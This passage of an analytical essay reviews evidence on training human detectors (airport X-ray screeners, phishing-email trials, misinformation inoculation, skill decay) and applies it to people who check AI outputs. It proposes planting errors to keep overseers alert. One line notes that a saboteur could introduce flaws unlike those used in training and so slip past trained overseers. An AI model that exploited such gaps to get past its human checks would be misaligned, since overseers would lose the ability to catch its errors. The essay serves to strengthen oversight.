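An airport X-ray machine can add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the use of this technique, called threat image projection, during routine screening. The screener has a limited time to report the threat. A message then appears, revealing that the image was false and whether the screener caught it. A different message appears if the screener raises an alarm about a bag with no added image.

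Most airports worldwide use threat image projection. It shows screeners apparent threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, because real bombs are so rare. Employers also use the results to monitor individual screeners.

### Twenty minutes a week

Screeners also practise on computers away from the checkpoint. One study followed 372 working screeners at two European airports for six months. At each airport, one group trained with a program called X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week, while the other used a conventional program, reportedly for the same amount of time.

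X-Ray Tutor shows an X-ray image of a bag for 15 seconds, and the screener either clicks on a prohibited item or passes the bag. The program then shows whether the decision was right and makes any prohibited item flicker on the screen. At first the items appear at an easy angle with little on top of them. As a screener gets better at spotting an item, the program rotates it, covers more of it and puts it in more cluttered bags. A session contains 150 to 300 images, and a screener sees roughly 2,000 to 4,000 in three months.

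Everyone took the same 256-image test at the start, after three months and after six months. Half the images contained a prohibited item. The researchers kept the scores secret for security reasons but published how much sensitivity (d′) improved relative to the spread between screeners.

| Gain after three months, in standard deviations between screeners | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X-Ray Tutor, items from its library | 1.19 | 1.77 |
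| X-Ray Tutor, similar items not in its library | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Conventional program, the same two sets of items | none | 0.24 and 0.32 |

A gain of one standard deviation would move an average screener above about 84% of the group's original scores, which is a large improvement for a little over four hours of practice. Greater suspicion alone can't explain the gain, because it is in d′.

Home-made bombs were the hardest items to spot at the start, but after six months the X-Ray Tutor groups found them slightly more easily than guns. Screeners almost never see a bomb at work, so they had more to learn about bombs. Detection of knives improved least, because knives are small and have few distinctive features. Another study, funded by the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, also found strong improvement in detecting guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items.

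The second row of the table is encouraging evidence that training transfers to new items, but the items outside the library were similar in shape to the ones inside it. An earlier study found that people performed much worse when they moved from the images they had practised on to new ones from the same categories. Practice may therefore help screeners recognise bombs that resemble familiar ones without preparing them for new designs. All the bombs in the airport study had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source, so the results don't apply to simpler devices.

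Several things suggest the true benefit is smaller. The test was part of X-Ray Tutor and used nearly the same display, which gave the group trained on it an advantage. The researchers don't describe assigning screeners to the groups at random, and they had to rely on the airports' reports of how long the other group trained. They also had a commercial interest. A newsletter from CASRA (2021) lists two of them as chairman and director, and CASRA's *News & Newsletter* page lists X-Ray Tutor as its product. But the benefit appeared at two airports, and the weak results of the conventional programs suggest that regular practice isn't enough if the examples are few and never get harder.

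### When threats are rare

Half the images in that test contained a threat, while almost no real bags do. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This is called the prevalence effect. It matters in medicine too, since only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

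People may miss more targets when targets are rare because they are less able to tell targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity) or because they need stronger evidence before raising an alarm (a higher criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The largest shifts in criterion came from small studies, so 1.80 may be too high, but most of the change was clearly in the criterion.

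A change of criterion alone can cause many misses. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a threat.

| | Criterion that suits a 50% base rate (c = 0) | Stricter criterion (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats missed, of 10 | 1.6 | 5 |
| False alarms, of 990 | 157 | 23 |
| All mistakes | 159 | 28 |

The stricter criterion triples the misses but cuts total mistakes by more than 80%. It would be a sensible response to rarity if a missed bomb were no worse than an unnecessary bag search. The prevalence effect is therefore not exactly a failure of attention, though attention may contribute. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage searches, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

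Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far the criterion moved, and earlier studies had found the effect in both radiologists and airport security officers. So a screener could gain a lot of skill from X-Ray Tutor and still miss many threats at the checkpoint. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners at work.

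### Bursts of practice

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, according to the same paper. These included having two people search together, making people respond more slowly, and adding common targets to the rare ones. Only one method raised detection of the rare targets. It interrupted long stretches of search, in which targets were rare and people got no feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right.

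The benefit carried over into the next stretch of rare targets, but false alarms rose too. The bursts seem to have worked by making people expect more targets, which lowers their criterion for reporting one. Threat image projection probably has a similar effect. If so, its planted images keep screeners willing to report a bomb, while computer practice improves their ability to recognise one.

The timing of feedback matters. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more when people got feedback after every image than when they got none. If only one image in 50 contains a target, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn to expect none. Feedback in Wolfe's bursts had the opposite effect because targets were common. Threat image projection also avoids the problem, because its messages follow planted images and alarms, not every harmless bag that a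 screener passes.

Employers could also pay more for finding rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets improved both speed and accuracy in finding them, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

Planting examples may not be the best use of a checker's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared catch trials, which are planted cases meant to keep people alert, with double screening, in which two people check each scan. It found that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Catch trials may still help, since the comparison was with adding a second reader, but an organisation with money for either might prefer the second reader.

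### Two large phishing trials

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks, a method called embedded training. Like failure exposure in the Berlin simulators, it is based on the idea that people learn most just after making a mistake.

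Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested phishing training at a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. They randomly chose half the participants to see a training page whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email, while the others saw none. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a similar trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Four groups got different training pages, and a fifth saw only an error message.

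| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | up to 8 |
| Untrained groups clicked on | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| Trained groups clicked on | 6.1% | 12.0% |

The company's click rates come from the published totals, assuming the two halves were the same size. The hospital system's rates are simple averages across its ten different emails.

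Training at the company seems to have done harm. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. The trained half also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training page gave people a false sense of security. Among the survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. The extra clicks are not in doubt, but this explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey.

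At the hospital system, training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The reduction was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. An attacker who chose a better subject could gain far more clicks than the training prevented.

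If the training pages caused the whole 1.7-point average difference, their effect on the people who saw them must have been larger. Staff were sent to a page only if they clicked, and fewer than 10% clicked in the first month, so most people in the trained groups had had no training when the second email arrived. The average is still the relevant result for the employer, which pays for a programme that covers everyone.

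Neither trial measured whether trained people also ignored more genuine emails, so the effect of training on false alarms is unknown. Part of the small gain at the hospital system could come from greater suspicion of all email.

### Seconds of training

Ho and colleagues found that over half of all visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and that people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson, in which they answered questions about an example email, had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw such a lesson but didn't finish it. For static pages, which people only had to read, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

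Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that interactive lessons teach people something, because people who finished static pages had also chosen to do so and did no better. But finishing an interactive lesson takes more effort, so the people who finish may already be more careful. The static-page result has a similar weakness, because only people who fail repeatedly can complete several pages. The analysis adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but perhaps not for everything that makes some people click often.

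One experiment suggests that the content of the training page hardly matters. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a partner company over six weeks. Training helped, but so did a message without a lesson that warned of consequences for failing again. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder. Delivering the lesson a day later worked about as well, and rewards for reporting phishing emails made no observable difference. Forcing the employees who fell for the most emails to complete the training didn't help significantly either. These employees seem to have lacked attention more than knowledge, like the code reviewers who found far more flaws once someone mentioned security.

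Two other studies add to the doubts about phishing training. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) drew that conclusion from an experiment with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails to 19,341 university staff. They estimated that clicking, and then seeing the training page, raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The study had no random assignment, and it can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click, because everyone who clicked was sent to a page. But the estimate varied with the page's design, falling to almost nothing for pages that appealed to emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report suspicious emails.

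In Lain and colleagues' first trial, warnings on the emails themselves worked much better than training. A short warning that an email looked suspicious cut clicks by 64%, and a longer one that gave reasons did about as well. The comparison favors the warnings, however, because the researchers put them only on fake phishing emails. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages, and people might learn to ignore the warnings.

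### Why screeners seem to learn more

The most obvious difference is that screeners with X-Ray Tutor practised for about 20 minutes every week, while people who clicked on a phishing email typically spent a few seconds on the lesson. All the screeners also got the training, whether or not they had just made a mistake. In the hospital trial, hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth, so avoiding one email is a poor reason to leave someone out of training.

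Screeners are also paid to look for threats, and nothing else on the screen competes for their attention. An employee opens an email to get some other job done, and checking for fraud interrupts that work. Many people who oversee AI are in the employee's position. A programmer who asks an agent for code wants a working feature, and will probably behave more like the employee than the screener unless checking becomes a separate task with its own time.

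The two kinds of training also differ in feedback. X-Ray Tutor gives the answer after every image, including harmless ones, so trainees learn from false alarms as well as misses. Someone who correctly ignores a fake phishing email usually isn't told they were right, and someone who wrongly ignores a genuine invoice may find out only when the supplier complains. In Lain and colleagues' first trial, staff who got positive feedback on their reports later reported more emails.

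Phishing emails also change faster than weapons do. A bomb needs certain parts and a gun has a roughly fixed shape, so the shapes screeners learn this year will mostly still be useful next year. A phisher can write about anything from parcels to parking fines. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked were more likely to click again when the next email used similar tricks, the opposite of what one would expect if they had learned to recognise those tricks. Perhaps some people are persistently vulnerable to a certain kind of message.

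But part of the gap may come from how researchers measured success. The screeners took an announced test in which half the bags contained threats, while the office workers received unannounced emails during the workday. Ho and colleagues point out that phishing training also tends to look effective in laboratory studies, where volunteers spend several minutes on the lesson and then take a test. A fairer comparison would measure whether X-Ray Tutor helps screeners catch unannounced fake threats at the checkpoint. Screener training would probably still show a larger benefit, because people spent so little time on the phishing lessons, but the difference might be much smaller.

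### Planting errors in an AI overseer's work

An organisation could use both airport methods for people who check AI outputs. Each week, the checkers would practise on a large, varied set of flawed and sound outputs and see the answer after each one. The organisation would also plant a few errors in their real work and then tell them whether they had caught them. The practice is meant to raise sensitivity, and the planted errors are meant to stop the criterion from rising when real flaws are rare.

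The prevalence effect is a good reason to try this, but the evidence comes mostly from studies of people searching images. Someone checking a contract has to understand it and compare it with other documents, and may not respond to rarity in the same way. The effect is also weaker without feedback, which overseers seldom get, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much the rarity of flaws affects them.

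Shape recognition is the part of screening least likely to carry over to checking AI outputs. Software can insert the same gun into thousands of bag images at any angle, but a believable flaw in a legal brief has to fit that brief, and a specialist may need an hour to write it. An AI system could produce flaws faster, but they might share a style that overseers learn to spot, just as experts recognised AI-written articles by the words AI tends to favour. Whatever flaws the training includes, a saboteur could also choose a different kind.

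Planting errors in real work is also riskier with documents than with luggage. A projected bomb can't explode, but a false figure left in a report can do harm. The organisation would have to record every planted error and hold each document back until someone had removed the error. Staff might also resent the tests. The company in Lain and colleagues' first trial had to cancel one fake email, which imitated a chief executive, because it caused too much confusion.

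The experiments on AI oversight described above used planted errors to test people, or to train them in a few short sessions. None planted errors in people's ordinary work for weeks or months. A trial of routine planting could randomly assign half of an organisation's overseers to receive planted errors with feedback. After a few months, both groups would check the same set of outputs, some with hidden flaws, including kinds that nobody had planted before. Flaws would have to be about as rare as in normal work, because a test with flaws in half the outputs would hide the problem that planting is supposed to solve. The researchers would also need to count how many sound outputs each group rejected, since in Wolfe's experiments the extra catches came with extra false alarms.

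## Follow-up studies: how long training gains last

The airport screeners who trained with X-Ray Tutor practised every week for six months, so their results can't show how much skill they would have kept if they had stopped. Many AI overseers will take one course and then do the job for years. Their alertness can drop within an hour as the AI gets one case after another right, and their skill can fade over weeks or months. The AI oversight experiments described above provide a little evidence on alertness and almost none on lasting skill, so the evidence on longer periods has to come from other jobs.

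### Fading within a session

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether correct outputs undo the alertness people gain from seeing a failure. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects straight after a program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. In the Berlin life-support simulator, Manzey and colleagues found that students who had seen one wrong diagnosis kept opening 97.4% of the necessary readings through 20 correct diagnoses.

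Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check the aid less as they trusted it more. On their account, each correct diagnosis raises trust, and people who skip a check without consequences skip more. A failure has the opposite, stronger effect. The students' trust ratings fitted this account, since it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one wrong one, but their checking didn't.

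The results conflict partly because the Berlin figure measures how much students checked, while the programmers' figure measures how many defects they fixed. The Berlin evidence on errors is much weaker, because after 20 correct diagnoses the groups with and without an early failure differed by only one error. The programmers seem to have kept checking, but after a correct program their checks more often stayed generic, or they stopped before working out what the results meant.

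The students also knew much more clearly what to check. Most diagnoses had two to four readings that would confirm or disprove them, and the students had spent hours learning which ones. Even students who had never seen the aid fail opened 92% of these readings, so the early failure only had to strengthen an existing routine. The programmers had done two short practice problems and had to invent a test for each new program. People may well keep up a routine through a run of successes better than a general intention to be careful. But the programmers who encountered a defect right after a failure had no routine either, and they fixed half of those defects, so the lack of a routine can't explain the whole drop.

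Differences in difficulty can't explain it either, since Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for them. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the one success in 11 comes from only six people over both rounds of the experiment. These six therefore fixed at most one defect in the second round, while the other participants, who had also just seen their first results, fixed more than half. The six may have become less alert each time, or they may have been weaker programmers.

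The Berlin result is the more reliable of the two, at least for checking, and it suggests teaching overseers a set routine before showing them a failure. To test this directly, researchers could teach half of a group of programmers to write one test for each requirement, show everyone a silent defect they had missed, and then vary the number of correct programs before the next defect. Such a study would cover only a few hours, though, and Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in real workplaces.

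### Phishing recognition over a year

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed record of a detection skill over months. Staff at a German state surveying office had to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on computer security. In the part on phishing, an instructor showed example emails, asked the audience whether each was genuine, and explained the answer. Staff then judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. A different group took the test at each interval, so nobody in the table below had practised on an earlier test.

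| Time since the tutorial | People tested | Sensitivity, d′ | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the d′ values. The tutorial raised the catch rate from about 62% to 80%, and the criterion didn't change significantly, so people had become better at recognising phishing and not just more suspicious.

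The results from Reinheimer and colleagues suggest that people lost about half the gain within four months and may have kept about a third of it for the rest of the year. The researchers conclude instead that the effect had worn off after six months, because from then on scores were no longer significantly above the starting level. That conclusion relies too heavily on the significance threshold. The six-month gain of 0.34 has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way, so it could be zero or as large as the gain at four months. The group tested at 12 months did slightly better than those tested at six and eight, but the difference is probably noise.

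The comparison has some weaknesses. The "before" group came from staff who attended later tutorials, while most people in the delayed groups had attended in October 2018. No untrained group was tested at the later dates, so news reports or office conversations about phishing could have raised everyone's scores. People also knew the test was about phishing, so it measured how well they could still spot fraud when looking for it rather than how they handled their everyday email.

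### Whether reminders help

Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave four other groups a reminder and tested them immediately. They retested three of these groups six months later.

| Reminder | d′ straight after it | d′ six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Text with pictures | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| Video | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Two interactive example emails | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| Short text, with detection advice only | 1.56 | not tested |
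| None | 1.45 | 1.55 |

A few of these values differ between the paper's text and its tables, and this table uses the ones from the text. The bottom row comes from the groups in the previous table.

The paper recommends the video and the interactive examples, and the office decided to send both to all staff every six months. But the evidence for preferring these two formats is weaker than that suggests. At 12 months, the group that had read the longer text scored significantly above the starting level and about as high as the other two groups, though the paper's conclusion doesn't mention the longer text. The interactive examples also made people significantly more inclined to call an email phishing immediately after the reminder.

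It isn't clear that the reminders worked better than no reminder. Reinheimer and colleagues compared each group with staff who had not yet had the tutorial, but a comparison with trained staff who had no reminder is more useful. At 12 months, that difference was between about 0.2 and 0.4. Each reminded group had only 12 to 17 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the three longer reminders took most people between seven and ten minutes, compared with half a day for the tutorial, so even a small benefit might justify them.

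### Training against misinformation

Studies of misinformation have much larger samples. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people in total. They used "inoculation", which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them weakened examples of the methods used. The inoculation was either a text about a misleading petition on climate science, a game in which players pretend to spread fake news, or a short video about manipulative emotional language.

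| Effect compared with an untrained group, in standard deviations | Text | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| After 8 or 9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (not significant) | not tested |
| After 29 days | 0.28 | not significant | 0.23 |
| After 29 days, with a booster on day 8 or 9 | 0.48 | not significant | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days, and then much less over the next three weeks. The table's video column comes from the last experiment. According to the paper's discussion, the video's effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster, so how long it lasts is less certain than it appears from the table.

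The columns also measure different things. After the text, people estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which measures a belief rather than a detection skill. After the game, they rated how reliable misleading posts were, and greater suspicion alone could lower those ratings. Only the video experiment tested how well people told manipulative posts from neutral ones, so it is the closest of the three to an overseer's task. Its effect was the smallest at first but faded the least.

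Maertens and colleagues compared three boosters for the video. One repeated the original video, one warned people again about the threat of misinformation, and one explained again, without the warning, how to recognise emotional manipulation. After 29 days, the effects were 0.25, 0.26 and 0.44 respectively, against 0.23 with no booster. The repeat and the warning added almost nothing, while the explanation seems to have helped a good deal. Across the experiments, how much people remembered of the training predicted the lasting effect better than how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. If this holds for overseers, a short lesson on how to find AI mistakes is a better refresher than a yearly email saying that AI makes them.

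Testing people after training can also help the effect last. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, a 2021 study from the same line of research, compared people who played the fake-news game with people who played Tetris. When researchers tested the players at regular intervals, the effect stayed stable for at least three months. In a second experiment without the regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. A third experiment found no sign that people had memorised their answers. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, reached a similar conclusion with a video and a game.

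Many follow-up results are hard to interpret because the first test may itself help people retain the skill. A study that tests people straight after a lesson and again a month later may therefore overstate how long the gains from the lesson alone would last. Employers could benefit from the same effect, since a periodic test on planted errors would measure whether overseers still had the skill and might help them keep it.

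### How fast skills fade in general

Earlier reviews of skill decay, including a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, concluded that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it. Those reviews covered relatively few studies, most with gaps of only days or weeks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports, many with longer gaps. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and people lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without using the skill. They lost half of their gain in speed after about 13 months.

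These figures apply to skills that involve movement, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe, so they are not a sound basis for scheduling refresher courses for overseers. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation on the same body of research, excludes tests in which people only recognise the right answer, so spotting a false citation would not have counted. Retention also varies a lot around the averages. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had qualified in it.

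Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered knowledge as well as skills and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss was 0.08 when less than a day had passed and between 0.24 and 0.84 after longer gaps, but it didn't grow steadily with time. Testing people would therefore be a better way to decide when they need retraining than looking only at how much time has passed.

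### Disuse and forgetting

People can stop using a skill without forgetting it. An overseer who can no longer check a citation when they try has forgotten how and needs another lesson. One who still knows how but has got out of the habit may need more time, a reminder or a reason to bother. Long disuse can lead to forgetting, and even someone who works every day can fall out of practice if an automated aid does the part they used to do.

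Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied how prolonged use of automation affects airline pilots' ability to fly by hand. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. When the researchers switched off all the automation, crews had to hold a picture of the flight in their heads and keep updating it, which Casner called "flat-out intellectual work" in a report by Inside Science. How well pilots keep these mental skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is on.

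The first of Manzey and colleagues' two experiments fits that idea, although students used an aid for only two hours. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair became slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand, while students who still did that work themselves improved. But no group became worse at diagnosing faults, which all of them had kept practising by checking the aid's diagnoses.

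Checking AI outputs is mostly mental work, so the skill may fade as pilots' ability to track their position did, rather than last as their ability to handle the controls did. Overseers practise the skill when they work out what a document should say before approving it, but not when they skim it, however many documents they approve. An employer could test whether people have forgotten the skill or just aren't using it by planting errors in their ordinary work, then giving them an announced test with similar errors. People who miss the planted errors but catch the ones in the test still have the skill.

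### A follow-up study for AI overseers

In the experiments described above, the longest stated gap between teaching people about an AI system and testing them is two days, in Clerc and colleagues' study of French pupils. The gap was a week in one simulator experiment, but that involved an older kind of aid. These studies therefore give no figure for how much of the training an overseer retains after a month or a year. Any estimate based on phishing studies would be a guess, because phishing emails and AI errors differ too much and the AI may change in the meantime.

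To measure how long the gains last, researchers could randomly assign half of a large group of overseers to practise finding planted errors, with feedback, while the other half spent the same time on unrelated training. They would test people immediately afterwards and after one, three, six and 12 months. Different people from each half should take the test on each date, because repeated testing might help maintain the skill. An extra trained group could take every test to measure how much repeated testing helps.

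Each test would need new items, both sound and flawed, including kinds of flaws the training did not cover. The researchers should assign sets of items to dates at random, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for forgetting, and give no feedback until the end, so that people don't relearn the skill during the test. Half the items could come from the model people trained on and half from the newest one. If scores fell only on the newest model's outputs, the cause would be outdated training rather than forgetting.

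Such a study would have to be large. Suppose training raises scores by one standard deviation and half of that gain remains after six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting what remains, researchers would need to test about 63 trained and 63 untrained people at six months, or 630 people across all five dates. Most of Reinheimer and colleagues' delayed groups had about 35. Another 63 trained people could take a ten-minute refresher at six months and the test at 12 months. Comparing them with trained people who had no refresher would show how much the refresher added, which the phishing study was too small to establish.
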